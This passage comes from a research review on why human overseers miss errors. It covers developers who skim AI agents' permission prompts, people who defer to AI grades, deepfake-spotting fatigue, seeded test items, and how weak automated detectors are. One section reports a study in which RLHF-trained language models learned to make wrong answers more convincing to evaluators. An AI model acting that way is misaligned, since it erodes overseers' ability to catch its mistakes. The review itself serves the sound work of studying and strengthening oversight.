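People did much better in a smaller experiment that reported both kinds of error. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of errands. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

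The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones and 5.9% of the necessary ones. That gives a d′ of about 1.8 and a criterion of about 0.66, so they separated the two kinds fairly well but leaned toward approval. Part of that leaning comes from a single action, phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 let the assistant do. Yan counted this as an error, but many people would consider it helpful. Without that action, they blocked 68% of the unrequested ones.

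Several differences could explain why Yan's participants outperformed Anthropic's testers. Seven of Yan's 18 actions deserved rejection, whereas Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command in a whole session. Yan's prompts described each action in everyday language, including the data, recipient or amount of money involved. Yan's session was also too short to cause much fatigue. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference mattered.

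Cutting the number of prompts did not make people more careful. Another 35 participants first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18 but blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Setting rules may have made them feel protected. The experiment is a weak test of fatigue because it used so few prompts, and Yan also recruited some of this group later, without random assignment.

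### What developers do at work

Many developers admit to skimming AI agents' permission requests or approving them by default. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which cancelled out the time the agent was supposed to save.

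Many developers try to save their attention for risky requests. In the same survey, 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at unexpected ones. This is a reasonable use of limited attention, but it works only if they look long enough to notice that a request is risky. Anthropic's testers mostly approved commands that should have stood out.

People who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among other developers, 67% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A harmful command may leave no trace in the finished code, so reviewing the code afterwards doesn't make up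 for approving the command unread.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they heard of and how many requests they approved. Developers who inspected line-by-line lists of changes were less likely to approve several sensitive types of action without reading them. Having something concrete to check may help, or the developers who inspect these lists may be more careful in general.

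Both surveys rely on what volunteers said about themselves, and people probably overstate how carefully they read.

Gomes and McPeak, writing for the coding tool Cursor, warn that people stop reading permission prompts after seeing enough of them. Many overseers switch the prompts off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that weak human review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for a proper decision. A few cases involved both problems.

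The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic usage data from early 2026, in which new users allowed full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions and experienced users did so more often. Wu and colleagues note that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. These users may still be overseeing the agent, but by watching its work and stepping in when something looks wrong instead of approving each step. That would reduce the number of approval prompts, but users would then have to watch for rare signals, and their attention can lapse during that task too.

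### Persuasive answers that are wrong

An overseer who reads everything can still approve a wrong answer if it is convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small language models that are now far out of date. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. People can rate an answer highly because it looks right, so the training may make wrong answers more convincing.

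Wen and colleagues compared answers from before and after such training. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long text. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each computer program and could run tests on it. The question-answering model went through two versions of the training, each using a different score in place of human approval. Wen and colleagues call accepting a wrong answer a false positive. This report counts it as a miss because the error is the signal to be detected, so the table converts their figures into hit rates.

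| Task | Time limit | Wrong answers caught before training | Wrong answers caught after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, training score specific to the task | 3 minutes | 59% | 35% |
| Questions, general training score | 3 minutes | 53% | 30% |
| Programs | 10 minutes | 70% | 52% |

After training, the models were hardly any better at the tasks, but people approved their answers more often. Evaluators did not put in less effort, since they used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the models' training and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. Their overall error rate rose by 7 to 16 percentage points, so any gain from correct answers becoming more convincing did not make up for the extra misses. That points to a loss of sensitivity, although the evidence is incomplete without separate false alarm rates.

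Time pressure may have contributed, but the experiment can't show how much, because every evaluator had a time limit. With more time, they might have found the flaw in a misleading argument, or they might have reread it and still believed it.

Seeing arguments for both sides can help people catch an AI system's mistakes. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people judged answers from a language model, and some also saw arguments the model had written for each of the two possible answers. When the model's own guess was wrong, those people were more accurate than people who hadn't seen the arguments. This was an exploratory analysis, so the finding needs repeating. The study found no evidence that people who discussed a question with the model were more accurate than the model alone.

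People can also defer to an AI system even when they have evidence that it is wrong. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave each of 1,339 Greek teachers one student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10. The fair grade was 8 in one version of the exercise and 2 in the other, which the teachers could work out from a list that marked every answer as correct or incorrect. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and others read that an AI system had.

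When the grade was too harsh, teachers who thought an AI system had given it set their own grades further from the fair one than teachers who thought a colleague had. They were off by an average of 1.59 points with the AI label and 1.39 with the colleague label. The researchers' statistical model estimated the difference at 0.3 points, or 22%. When the grade was too generous, the label made no significant difference. Each teacher judged only one exercise, so neither fatigue nor a long record of accurate grades can explain the deference. However, the experiment included no correct grades, so it doesn't show whether the AI label changed teachers' ability to tell wrong grades from correct ones or their willingness to overrule a grade.

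AI-written code can be hard to review because it looks plausible and there is so much of it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount that agents produce. Salerno and colleagues describe a study in which software projects accepted code changes co-written by AI faster than purely human ones, with fewer recorded comments and reviews. The AI-assisted changes may have been simpler, so this finding alone doesn't prove that reviewers were careless. Salerno and colleagues also describe an eye-tracking experiment in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall.

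## Measuring a review team and helping it judge better

A moderation team on a night shift may be tired, rushed and watching compressed video, in a queue where fakes are rare. The table estimates how these conditions together could affect the review of 10,000 items, 100 of them fake. The first row uses a neutral criterion and the baseline sensitivity that Josephs and colleagues measured. The other rows use assumed values, chosen to be plausible given the separate experiments, which nobody has measured in a working team. Each row keeps the changes from the row above.

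| Assumed state of the team | d′ | c | Lapses | Fakes caught, of 100 | Real items flagged, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good conditions | 1.29 | 0 | none | 74 | 2,570 |
| Less able to tell fake from real | 0.8 | 0 | none | 66 | 3,410 |
| Also reluctant to say "fake" | 0.8 | 0.5 | none | 46 | 1,820 |
| Also inattentive on one item in five | 0.8 | 0.5 | 20% | 37 | 1,460 |

The team in the last row catches half as many fakes as the team in the first, but its manager might think it was doing better. It wrongly flags about 1,100 fewer real items, so fewer customers complain, and the share of its flags that are correct falls only slightly, from 2.8% to 2.5%. None of these figures include the 63 missed fakes.

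The real losses could be larger or smaller, because nobody knows how they combine. Josephs and colleagues suggest that the effects of different viewing conditions may stack, but each of their groups faced only one. Their paper misprints d′ for compression, so the estimates here use values calculated from each group's average rates, which put the baseline at 1.20 instead of 1.29. Suppose a distracted viewer watches a heavily compressed, two-second clip. If only the worst of the three problems mattered, d′ would fall from 1.20 to 0.67. If each problem removed the same proportion of sensitivity as it did alone, d′ would be 0.42, and if each subtracted the same amount as it did alone, 0.18. With a neutral criterion, the viewer would catch 63% of fakes in the first case, 58% in the second and 54% in the third.

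### Seeded test items

A seeded test item is a known fake or error that a manager places in the normal flow of work to see whether reviewers catch it. Managers can use these items to measure the hit rate, which can't be calculated from ordinary records because nobody knows how many fakes got through.

The number of items needed depends on the hit rate, H, and the acceptable margin of error, m. For a 95% interval:

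n = 1.96² × H(1 − H) ÷ m²

Estimating a hit rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 test items, and estimating it to within five takes about 384. If one item in 50 is a test, a reviewer has to judge 4,800 items to see 96 tests, which takes 40 hours at 30 seconds per item. Ten reviewers could do it in half a day, but this would estimate the team's hit rate, not each reviewer's.

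Measuring a decline takes many more test items. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 40% during a shift, a manager needs nearly 400 items from the start of shifts and as many from the end. An estimate of d′ from 96 items has an uncertainty of about 0.26, roughly as large as the loss that short clips or distraction caused in the video experiment.

The false alarm rate is easier to find because, when 99% of items are real, it nearly equals the share of all items that the team flags. In the last row of the table, the team flags 15.0% of all items and 14.7% of the real ones. A manager who knows the hit rate and the false alarm rate can calculate d′ and c. The manager can also estimate lapses by adding some very crude fakes, because an attentive reviewer would catch nearly all of them.

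#### Projected threats at airports

Airports have the most experience with this method. Threat image projection places a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. According to *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005), the screener learns from a message whether she caught the projected threat within a set time. She also gets a message if she raises an alarm when the software has projected nothing.

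The idea predates airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

Projection works well for measuring how often screeners detect threats, whereas real bombs are far too rare to provide a hit rate. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues note that airports worldwide use projection this way, and the hit rate of about 95% in the study of night and early-morning shifts came from it.

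There is less evidence that projection improves detection. It makes targets more common and gives screeners feedback, a combination that helped in some of the experiments on rare targets. But those experiments used concentrated bursts of targets, while projection spreads a few over a whole shift. Maguire and Dunn wrote US aviation authorities a plan for testing whether projection improves and maintains screeners' detection of explosives, but the plan does not include results. The improvement that Schwaninger and Wales report in their title came with computer-based training, in which software adapts the difficulty to each screener.

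Test items must also look like real cases. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, warn that some projected threats look artificial, which could undermine the method. If a reviewer's true hit rate is 50% but she recognizes a quarter of the test items as tests, her measured rate will be 62.5%. She could recognize a seeded deepfake by an odd file name or a missing upload history, or because she has seen it in an old public collection.

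Seeding a queue with test fakes can also change the hit rate it is meant to measure. If 1% of a queue is fake and managers add one test fake for every 50 items, fakes become about three times as common. Reviewers may then be more willing to say "fake", and their hit rate could fall again if the tests stopped. Test items for overseers must also be harmless, like the altered permission prompts in Anthropic's study.

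### Breaks, rotation and shorter shifts

Breaks should help with lapses of attention and with reviewers' growing reluctance to flag items during a session, but they can't restore detail that compression has removed or replace sleep. The evidence comes almost entirely from other detection tasks. No published experiment appears to have tested whether breaks help people who judge AI fakes.

An experiment in *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) suggests that performance can drop within a short session. Participants' accuracy at detecting fake news fell from 71.2% on the first ten news fragments to 60.9% on the 21st to 30th, while their accuracy at telling whether AI had written a fragment stayed at about 56%.

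The researchers suggest that judging content may take more mental effort than judging its origin. But accuracy on origin was close to chance, so it had little room to fall. They also combined answers from everyone who reached each position, including people who later dropped out, and describe the trend as exploratory. The trend is a reason to test breaks on this kind of work, but it does not show that breaks would help.

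Research on airport screeners is mixed on how long people should work. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study based on projected threats in which the hit rate dropped by 2% after ten minutes when the workload was high, then declined faster as the shift went on. But in the airport comparison described earlier, screeners who worked for up to an hour, taking breaks when they wanted, did as well as those who stopped after 20 minutes.

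European Union rules allow screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that little is known about how performance changes over that time, and that longer sessions would be more practical for many airports. A content moderation company that copied the limit would have little evidence that 20 minutes is the best session length.

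A single team is unlikely to find the best schedule from its own data. Detecting a drop in the hit rate from 74% to 72% would take about 7,700 seeded items at each point in the shift.

The worked estimate also shows roughly what breaks could achieve. If breaks removed every lapse, the tired team would catch 46% of the fakes it looked at instead of 37%. But a ten-minute break every hour would leave time for only five sixths of the queue, so the team would catch about 38 of the 100 fakes, almost no gain unless the company hired more reviewers. The 30-second interruptions that reduced the decline in one clock experiment would take up no more than a tenth of the time. If they also removed every lapse, the team would catch about 41.

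Rotation loses less working time than breaks because people do other useful work between sessions. It seems more likely to help if moderators switch to a different kind of work, such as answering appeals, than if they only switch from videos to images. This is a guess based on research into monotonous tasks, and nobody has tested it on moderators. For a reviewer who has been awake all night, a shorter shift or a later start addresses the cause more directly than breaks or rotation.

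### Training

Training can improve detection of AI-generated faces for months. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people on faces from one of five generators. Half of the test showed single images, and the other half showed a real face beside a fake one.

Between two such tests, everyone watched a video about common flaws and answered practice questions with explanations. The general version of this training covered all five generators in five minutes, while the specific version took one to three minutes and covered only the generator in that person's test. The table shows average accuracy on single images before and after training.

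| Generator | General training | Specific training |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 57% → 68% | 58% → 68% |
| StyleGAN3 | 65% → 72% | 65% → 79% |
| GRAM-HD | 73% → 77% | 70% → 83% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88% → 81% | 89% → 97% |
| GPT-5 | 75% → 76% | 82% → 94% |

The study had no untrained group, so practice may explain part of the improvement. But practice can't easily explain why specific training worked so much better on images from Stable Diffusion and GPT-5. After general training, people wrongly flagged more real photographs in three of the five groups, including the Stable Diffusion and GPT-5 groups. They had learned a long list of possible flaws, and real photographs have some of them too.

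Generator-specific training would be harder to use at work. People in the experiment saw fakes only from the generator they had studied, but a moderator rarely knows which generator made a suspicious image. The experiment doesn't show how well someone trained on GPT-5 faces would detect faces made by Stable Diffusion.

Five months later, 342 of the participants retook the second test without repeating the training. Accuracy had not fallen significantly in any of the 20 comparisons, and results on new images were similar. But each comparison involved only about 34 people and ten questions, so any one of them could easily have missed a six-point drop. People who remembered the training well may also have been more willing to return.

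Even so, this is much better evidence of lasting benefit than earlier work provided. None of the experiments reviewed by Somoray and colleagues included a follow-up, and only two measured people before and after an intervention.

The training experiment did not deliberately tire, distract or rush its participants, and Guo and colleagues list time pressure among the questions for future research. Training that still helps after five months may not help a tired reviewer at 4 a.m. She still has to remember the list of flaws and look for each one, which she may stop doing when her attention lapses. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* tested people under a light mental load and recommended education for those who struggle, but did not train anyone.

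### Written tips

Tips cost less than training, but they can make people more suspicious without making them much better at telling fake from real. In *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces*, Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022) showed 280 people 20 faces each, drawn from equal pools of photographs and StyleGAN2 images. One group first looked at 20 labelled fakes. Two others read a list of ten telltale flaws, such as mismatched earrings, and one of these groups also saw a reminder of the list under every face. A control group did an unrelated task.

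The d′ and c values below come from applying the standard formulas to the average rates. The last column shows how many extra real items each group would flag for every extra fake it caught, compared with the control group, if 1% of items were fake.

| Group | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c | Extra false alarms per extra fake caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.22 | – |
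| Labelled examples | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.55 | −0.03 | 85 |
| Tips | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 25 |
| Tips with reminders | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.76 | −0.12 | 45 |

Looking at examples changed people's criterion, meaning how readily they called an image fake, and almost nothing else. The tips may have raised sensitivity a little, but the differences in overall accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant. People who knew the listed flaws still often cited them when they rejected real photographs.

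A larger experiment had better results. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or one of five short lessons: a written list of common errors, the same list with pictures, a game of finding the errors, practice with feedback, and an explanation of how image generators work. The lessons improved detection of fakes by up to 13 percentage points without making people significantly more suspicious of real images.

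Geissler and colleagues' training may have worked better because of the images used. They showed whole scenes and taught people to look for errors such as merged hands and wrong reflections, while Bray and colleagues used close-up faces from a generator whose flaws are much harder to see. Each person in Geissler and colleagues' experiment judged only five real images, so it could easily have missed an increase of about four percentage points in false alarms. In a queue of 10,000 items, reviewers would then flag about 400 more real items.

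Feedback seems to make tips more useful. Somoray and colleagues describe two experiments in which written tips alone did not improve accuracy, and a third in which tips combined with feedback after each answer improved it. They found no benefit from raising awareness of the dangers of deepfakes.

Neither tips experiment tested people who were tired or distracted. Geissler and colleagues' game had a 30-second timer, but only during the lesson. Bray and colleagues' reminders would at least spare a tired reviewer from having to remember the list. But reviewers might stop noticing them after a few hundred items, as people do with permission prompts.

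### Warnings and visible alerts

A general warning that fakes are present can lead people to reject real videos too. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, 45% of the people who received such a warning picked more than one of the five videos as fake, although only one was. About a fifth picked only the fake. This result is better than it sounds, because someone who judges each video correctly 65% of the time has only a 12% chance of getting all five right.

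The experiment can't show whether the warning helped, because people who weren't warned answered a different question, whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary. People who already knew about deepfakes said yes more often, but they were no better at noticing the actual deepfake. Knowing about the threat apparently made them more suspicious in general.

An alert about a particular video can help much more, if the software behind it is right. Josephs and colleagues tested one such alert, in which software finds the parts of a face that look wrong and magnifies their movement until the face ripples and warps. It is one of the few aids tested under poor viewing conditions. Viewers caught about 93% of the fakes altered this way even when the video was heavily compressed, and about as many when they were distracted.

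Those figures come from an ideal case in which the software altered only fake videos. A detector in real use would sometimes distort a real face, and viewers would probably conclude that the video was fake.

People can also resist a correct alert once they have made up their minds. In a second experiment, 298 people first rated each video and then saw a verdict that was always right, either as text or as a distorted face. They changed their answers more often after the distorted face. Even then, their accuracy on the fakes was only 64.4%, while following every alert would have scored 100%.

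People who were more confident at the start were less likely to change their answers, whether or not they were good at the task. A reviewer may therefore benefit more from seeing the alert before she answers, although that would also make her more likely to follow a wrong alert. The experiment did not compare alerts shown before an answer with alerts shown after it.

### Pooling several people's judgements

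Combining several people's judgements reduces errors that they don't share. Suppose each judge's impression of an item includes a random error with a variance of 1, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. Averaging n impressions leaves the distance between fake and real items unchanged, but it shrinks the variance of the error to [1 + (n − 1)ρ] ÷ n. Dividing the distance by the new standard deviation gives:

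d′ for n judges = d′ × √[n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)]

If judges' errors are independent, their correlation ρ is 0 and four judges have twice the sensitivity (d′) of one. If ρ is 0.35, four judges improve d′ by only 40%, and no number of judges can raise it by more than about 70%. Judges share errors when the item misleads them, for example because a fake has no visible flaw or a real face has strange lighting. In the experiment by Bray and colleagues, most people were wrong about one image in five, so a majority vote would get those images wrong however many people took part.

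The majority verdicts in the video experiment by Josephs and colleagues show both the benefit and the limit.

| Condition | Average individual | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 73% | 84% |
| Two-second clips | 69% | 82% |
| Counting digits | 68% | 80% |
| One fake in five | 78% | 82% |
| Heavy compression | 63% | 72% |

Each clip in the baseline test had about 15 verdicts. By the formula, the improvement from 73% to 84% corresponds to a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4, and an unlimited number of judges would reach only about 85%. Most of the improvement comes from the first few judges, as three would score about 80% and five about 82%.

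Pooling judgments also improved accuracy on compressed clips, but from a much lower starting point. Even a panel of unlimited size would score only about 74%, because every judge lacks the same evidence.

The paper gives an effect size of 0.01 for the drop in majority accuracy under distraction, from 84% to 80%, but this looks like a misprint for 0.10. The measure is Cohen's h, the difference between 2 × arcsin√p for the two proportions, which here is 2.319 − 2.214, or about 0.10. The same formula reproduces the paper's values for the other conditions. The corrected effect is still small, and part of it may come from the shorter test, in which each clip received only about half as many verdicts.

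#### Choosing a rule

A majority vote can make a team that is reluctant to flag fakes worse at catching them. In the worked estimate, each tired reviewer catches 37% of fakes, so most of them pass the typical fake. The table shows what would happen if three of these reviewers judged every item and made independent errors.

| Rule | Fakes caught, of 100 | Real items flagged, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
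| One reviewer decides | 37 | 1,460 |
| Flag if at least two of three say "fake" | 31 | 580 |
| Flag if any of the three says "fake" | 75 | 3,760 |

The majority rule removes most false alarms but also catches six fewer fakes. Flagging an item when any reviewer objects catches as many fakes as the rested reviewer in the first row of the original estimate, but it produces about 1,200 more false alarms and takes three times the work. If reviewers make the same errors, both rules will bring results closer to those of a single reviewer.

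A better method is to collect graded ratings, average them and choose a cut-off for the whole team. The team can then flag an item that makes three people slightly uneasy, even if none of them would have rejected it alone. Managers can also set the cut-off according to how much harm a miss would do, instead of leaving it to whoever is on shift. Averaging won't help much with items that nearly everyone misjudges, such as good voice clones.

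### Combining people with software

Postiglione and colleagues averaged graded ratings in this way and got larger gains. About six people judged each video, and people who had been more accurate on other videos were given more weight. A review team could calculate such weights from its reviewers' accuracy on seeded test items. The researchers then averaged the human result with the combined result of 95 automated detectors, weighting the two equally.

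| Judge | YouTube clips | Home phone videos |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 74% | 78% |
| One detector | 61% | 54% |
| People combined | 89% | 93% |
| Detectors combined | 87% | 61% |
| People and detectors combined | 94% | 92% |

A group of six people did about 15 percentage points better than one person, a larger gain than a group of 15 achieved in the experiment by Josephs and colleagues. The formula gives a correlation of only about 0.14 between the six people's errors. The gain may have been larger because graded ratings carry more information than yes-or-no answers, and because the videos may have contained fewer fakes that fooled everyone.

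Adding detection software improved accuracy on the YouTube clips but not on the phone videos, where the detectors were barely better than guessing. Giving the detectors half the weight did little harm there because most of their ratings were not extreme enough to outweigh the people's ratings. A team that mostly reviews poor phone footage would not become more accurate by adding detectors like these.

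Combining judgements also reduced confident mistakes. Postiglione and colleagues counted a failure whenever the estimated probability that a video was fake was off by more than 0.7. Individuals failed on 19% of the YouTube clips and 17% of the phone videos. Combining human ratings reduced these rates to 1.9% and 1.0%, and combining human and software ratings reduced both to zero.

The researchers attribute this to people and software making different mistakes, because no video caused a confident failure by both. But confident failures were so rare that chance alone would predict no overlap. On the YouTube clips, for example, people failed confidently on 19 of 1,000 videos and the detectors on one. Averaging also pulls ratings toward the middle, so the combined rating could be confidently wrong only if the people and the detectors were both wrong by a wide margin.

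The kinds of mistakes people and detectors made are better evidence. When only the people failed, they had usually accepted a fake, as in 14 of the 19 cases on YouTube and all eight on phone videos. In all eight cases where only the detectors failed, they had flagged a real video as fake. Software that leans toward "fake" could offset some of a tired reviewer's reluctance to reach that verdict, if it can also tell fakes from real videos.

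Nobody has tested the combination on tired people. Averaging will not cancel a problem the whole panel shares. If all six reviewers are at the end of the same night shift, their lapses may fall on different videos, but their criteria could all have risen. A manager could reduce this risk by drawing the panel from different shifts.

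## Safeguards that do not rely on a person noticing

A panel of reviewers is more likely to miss a fake when they are all tired or all watching the same poor copy. Other safeguards rely on software, a record attached to the file, or a fixed procedure. Some of these need details that re-encoding removes, and others still need a person to read a warning or complete a step. The last column of the table is mostly inference, because the experiments behind it did not test tired people.

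| Safeguard | On a badly degraded copy | With a tired user |
|---|---|---|
| Automated detector | Usually fails | Works if it acts alone, but people can ignore its flags |
| Exaggerating a fake's flaws | Only as good as the detector behind it | Probably works, because the distortion is obvious |
| Signed credential | Usually lost | Works only if an app displays it clearly |
| Watermark | Often survives | Works only if software reads it and displays a label |
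| Call-back to a known number | Unaffected | Fails if the person can skip it |
| Rule that blocks an action | Unaffected | Works unless someone can switch it off |

### Automated detectors

Liu and colleagues tested 18 detectors on the Reality Perception Gap benchmark, their collection of 10,000 videos put through simulated reposting. About 70% of the videos were AI-generated or AI-edited. All 18 detectors had publicly released code, so the results don't cover commercial products.

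When the detectors were set to wrongly flag 1% of real videos, the best one, WaveRep, caught 14.1% of the fakes. Skyra-RL caught 11.4%, and none of the others caught more than 4%. In a queue of 10,000 videos with 100 fakes, WaveRep would catch about 14 fakes and wrongly flag 99 real videos, so about one flag in eight would be correct.

People would probably do even worse at such a strict cut-off. The viewers who judged 22 clips from the benchmark had a d′ of 0.30, so by the standard formulas they would catch about 2% of fakes if they limited false alarms to 1%.

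The researchers could find the 1% cut-off because they knew which videos were real. A platform using one of these detectors would have to set the cut-off with other videos or accept the detector's default, and the defaults varied enormously.

| Detector | AUC | Hit rate, supplied cut-off | False alarm rate, supplied cut-off | Hit rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaveRep | 0.64 | 12% | 0.5% | 14% |
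| Skyra-RL | 0.60 | 28% | 2.5% | 11% |
| D3 | 0.69 | 74% | 44% | 1% |
| MM-Det | 0.50 | 96% | 98% | 1% |
| RINE | 0.49 | 0.4% | 0.1% | 1% |

D3 had the highest AUC, but it gave its most suspicious scores to real videos about as often as to fakes, so at a strict cut-off it was no better than guessing. At its supplied cut-off, it would flag more than 4,300 of the 9,900 real videos in the queue as fake.

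#### The re-encoding test

Liu and colleagues also tested the strongest detectors on a separate benchmark, on their own videos before any reposting, and on the same videos after up to 30 re-encodes. Comparing the results shows how much of the failure came from unfamiliar material and how much from compression. The table gives the AUC for three of the detectors.

| Detector | Separate benchmark | New videos, not re-encoded | New videos, re-encoded |
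|---|---|---|---|
| WaveRep | 0.98 | 0.93 | about 0.52 |
| Skyra-RL | 0.74 | 0.63 | about 0.57 |
| D3 | about 0.69 | about 0.69 | about 0.69 |

WaveRep worked well on new generators but relied on fine traces that compression removes. Skyra-RL, which is built on a model that interprets both images and language, lost more accuracy when the material changed than when it was re-encoded. Re-encoding hardly affected D3, which measures how a scene changes from frame to frame, but D3 was never very accurate.

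Almost all the damage happened within the first five re-encodes. In the main benchmark, 40% of the videos had gone through only one re-encode, so WaveRep probably found most of its fakes among those. If it caught about 1% of the rest, as guessing would, it caught about a third of the fakes that had been re-encoded once. Liu and colleagues don't report this breakdown, but this estimate suggests that a platform should run such a detector on the earliest copy it can get.

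Faults in the original recording caused other errors. D3's false alarm rate was 39 percentage points higher on real videos with camera faults, such as a lens repeatedly refocusing, than on other real videos. Skyra-RL's hit rate was about 13 points lower on footage of war, crime, accidents and disasters, where real recordings are often chaotic and fakes can do the most harm.

Unlike a detector, the person who reviews its flags gets tired. If seven flags in eight are wrong, reviewers may learn to dismiss them, much as developers learn to approve permission requests. A platform could avoid this by deleting flagged videos automatically, but it would then delete about seven genuine videos for every fake. With detectors this weak, it would be safer for a flag to trigger a step that takes little effort and can be reversed, such as a second check.

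Software does much better when the evidence is undamaged and the task is narrower. Anthropic's classifier for coding agents blocked 89% of dangerous commands, and human review caught only six more among 1,053.

#### False alarms on phone photos

Modern phones merge several exposures and use neural networks to remove noise and blur, so detectors might mistake ordinary photos for AI-generated ones. Von Stryk and Keuper (2026), in *LAION-Mobile*, tested 12 detectors on real phone photos from the web. Eleven were published methods, and the other was the researchers' own variant of one of these. Each detector judged 9,115 photos, except a very slow one that judged 738.

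The researchers set each detector's cut-off at its equal error rate, the point where the share of fakes it misses equals the share of real images it wrongly flags. With cut-offs set on images from older generators, five detectors flagged no more than 11% of the phone photos. With cut-offs set on recent AI images, all 12 flagged between 17% and 91%. The false alarm rate of one detector, UnivFD, rose from 0.2% to 39% on the same photos.

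Phone processing may have little to do with UnivFD's false alarms. UnivFD's AUC on recent images was only 0.60, and by the standard formulas, a detector that weak would wrongly flag about 43% of real images at its equal error rate, whatever camera took them. Two other detectors flagged about 90% of the phone photos, far more than weakness alone would explain, so something about these photos seems to have misled them.

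Von Stryk and Keuper compared phones with heavy neural processing and phones with none. With heavy processing, false alarms were higher for two detectors, lower for four and about the same for six. The evidence therefore doesn't show that heavier phone processing causes more false alarms, but the question is still open for current phones because almost none of the photos came from phones released in 2021 or later. Poor light made little difference to most detectors, though one flagged about 25 percentage points more real photos when the light was very low.

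A stricter cut-off would not make these detectors effective. When the researchers limited false alarms to 5% on the recent test images, no detector caught more than 13.5% of the fakes.

### Warnings that exaggerate a fake's flaws

Even an accurate detector helps viewers only if they notice and believe its warning. Josephs and colleagues tested an alert that makes a fake face ripple and warp, which is hard to overlook.

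In every viewing condition, people caught 93% to 95% of the altered fakes. They wrongly flagged 2% to 8% of the real clips, compared with 16% to 40% when the fakes were unaltered. The real clips were the same in both versions of the test, so viewers must have learned that a face that didn't ripple was probably real.

Viewers could rely on the rippling only because the researchers had altered every fake and no real clip. Suppose instead that WaveRep, at its 1% cut-off, triggered the alert on reposted videos, and that viewers called 95% of rippling clips and 3% of the others fake. They would catch about 16% of the fakes, compared with about 45% for unaided viewers in the survey of reposted clips. False alarms would fall from 33% to about 4%, but viewers would miss many more fakes because they had stopped looking for flaws themselves. Josephs and colleagues raise a similar concern, that people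 used to obvious distortions may become less sensitive to subtle ones.

The compression result is also limited because the researchers seem to have exaggerated the flaws before compressing the clips. A platform usually receives clips that are already compressed, so its software would have to find flaws that compression may have removed.

#### Text warnings and ignored advice

In the second experiment by Josephs and colleagues, the rippling face worked better than a written verdict for medium and difficult fakes, and equally well for fakes that were easy to spot. When people changed an answer, they moved it by about the same amount after either warning.

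In the second experiment, final accuracy on fakes was 64.4% with the distorted face, far below the 95% in the first. Viewers in the first experiment saw only the altered clip and learned after each answer whether they were right. In the second, viewers had already committed to an answer and got no feedback, so they could not learn that the advice was perfect. The second experiment also left out the easiest fakes.

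Other experiments have found similar reluctance to follow a model's advice. Josephs and colleagues cite one by Groh and colleagues in which people adjusted their answers only 24% of the time after seeing a model's estimate, and switched between "real" and "fake" only 12% of the time. In another, by Boyd and colleagues, people working with a model that was 90% accurate reached only 63% accuracy, much lower than if they had copied its answers.

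### Signed credentials and watermarks

Provenance is a record of where a file came from and what has happened to it. The main standard for recording it comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include technology and media companies. Its records, called Content Credentials, work like this:

1. A camera, editing program or AI generator writes statements about the file, such as when it made the file and whether it used AI.
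2. It calculates a short code, called a hash, from the file's contents. Changing those contents produces a different hash.
3. It signs the statements and the hash with a secret key. A certificate links that key to a company or person.
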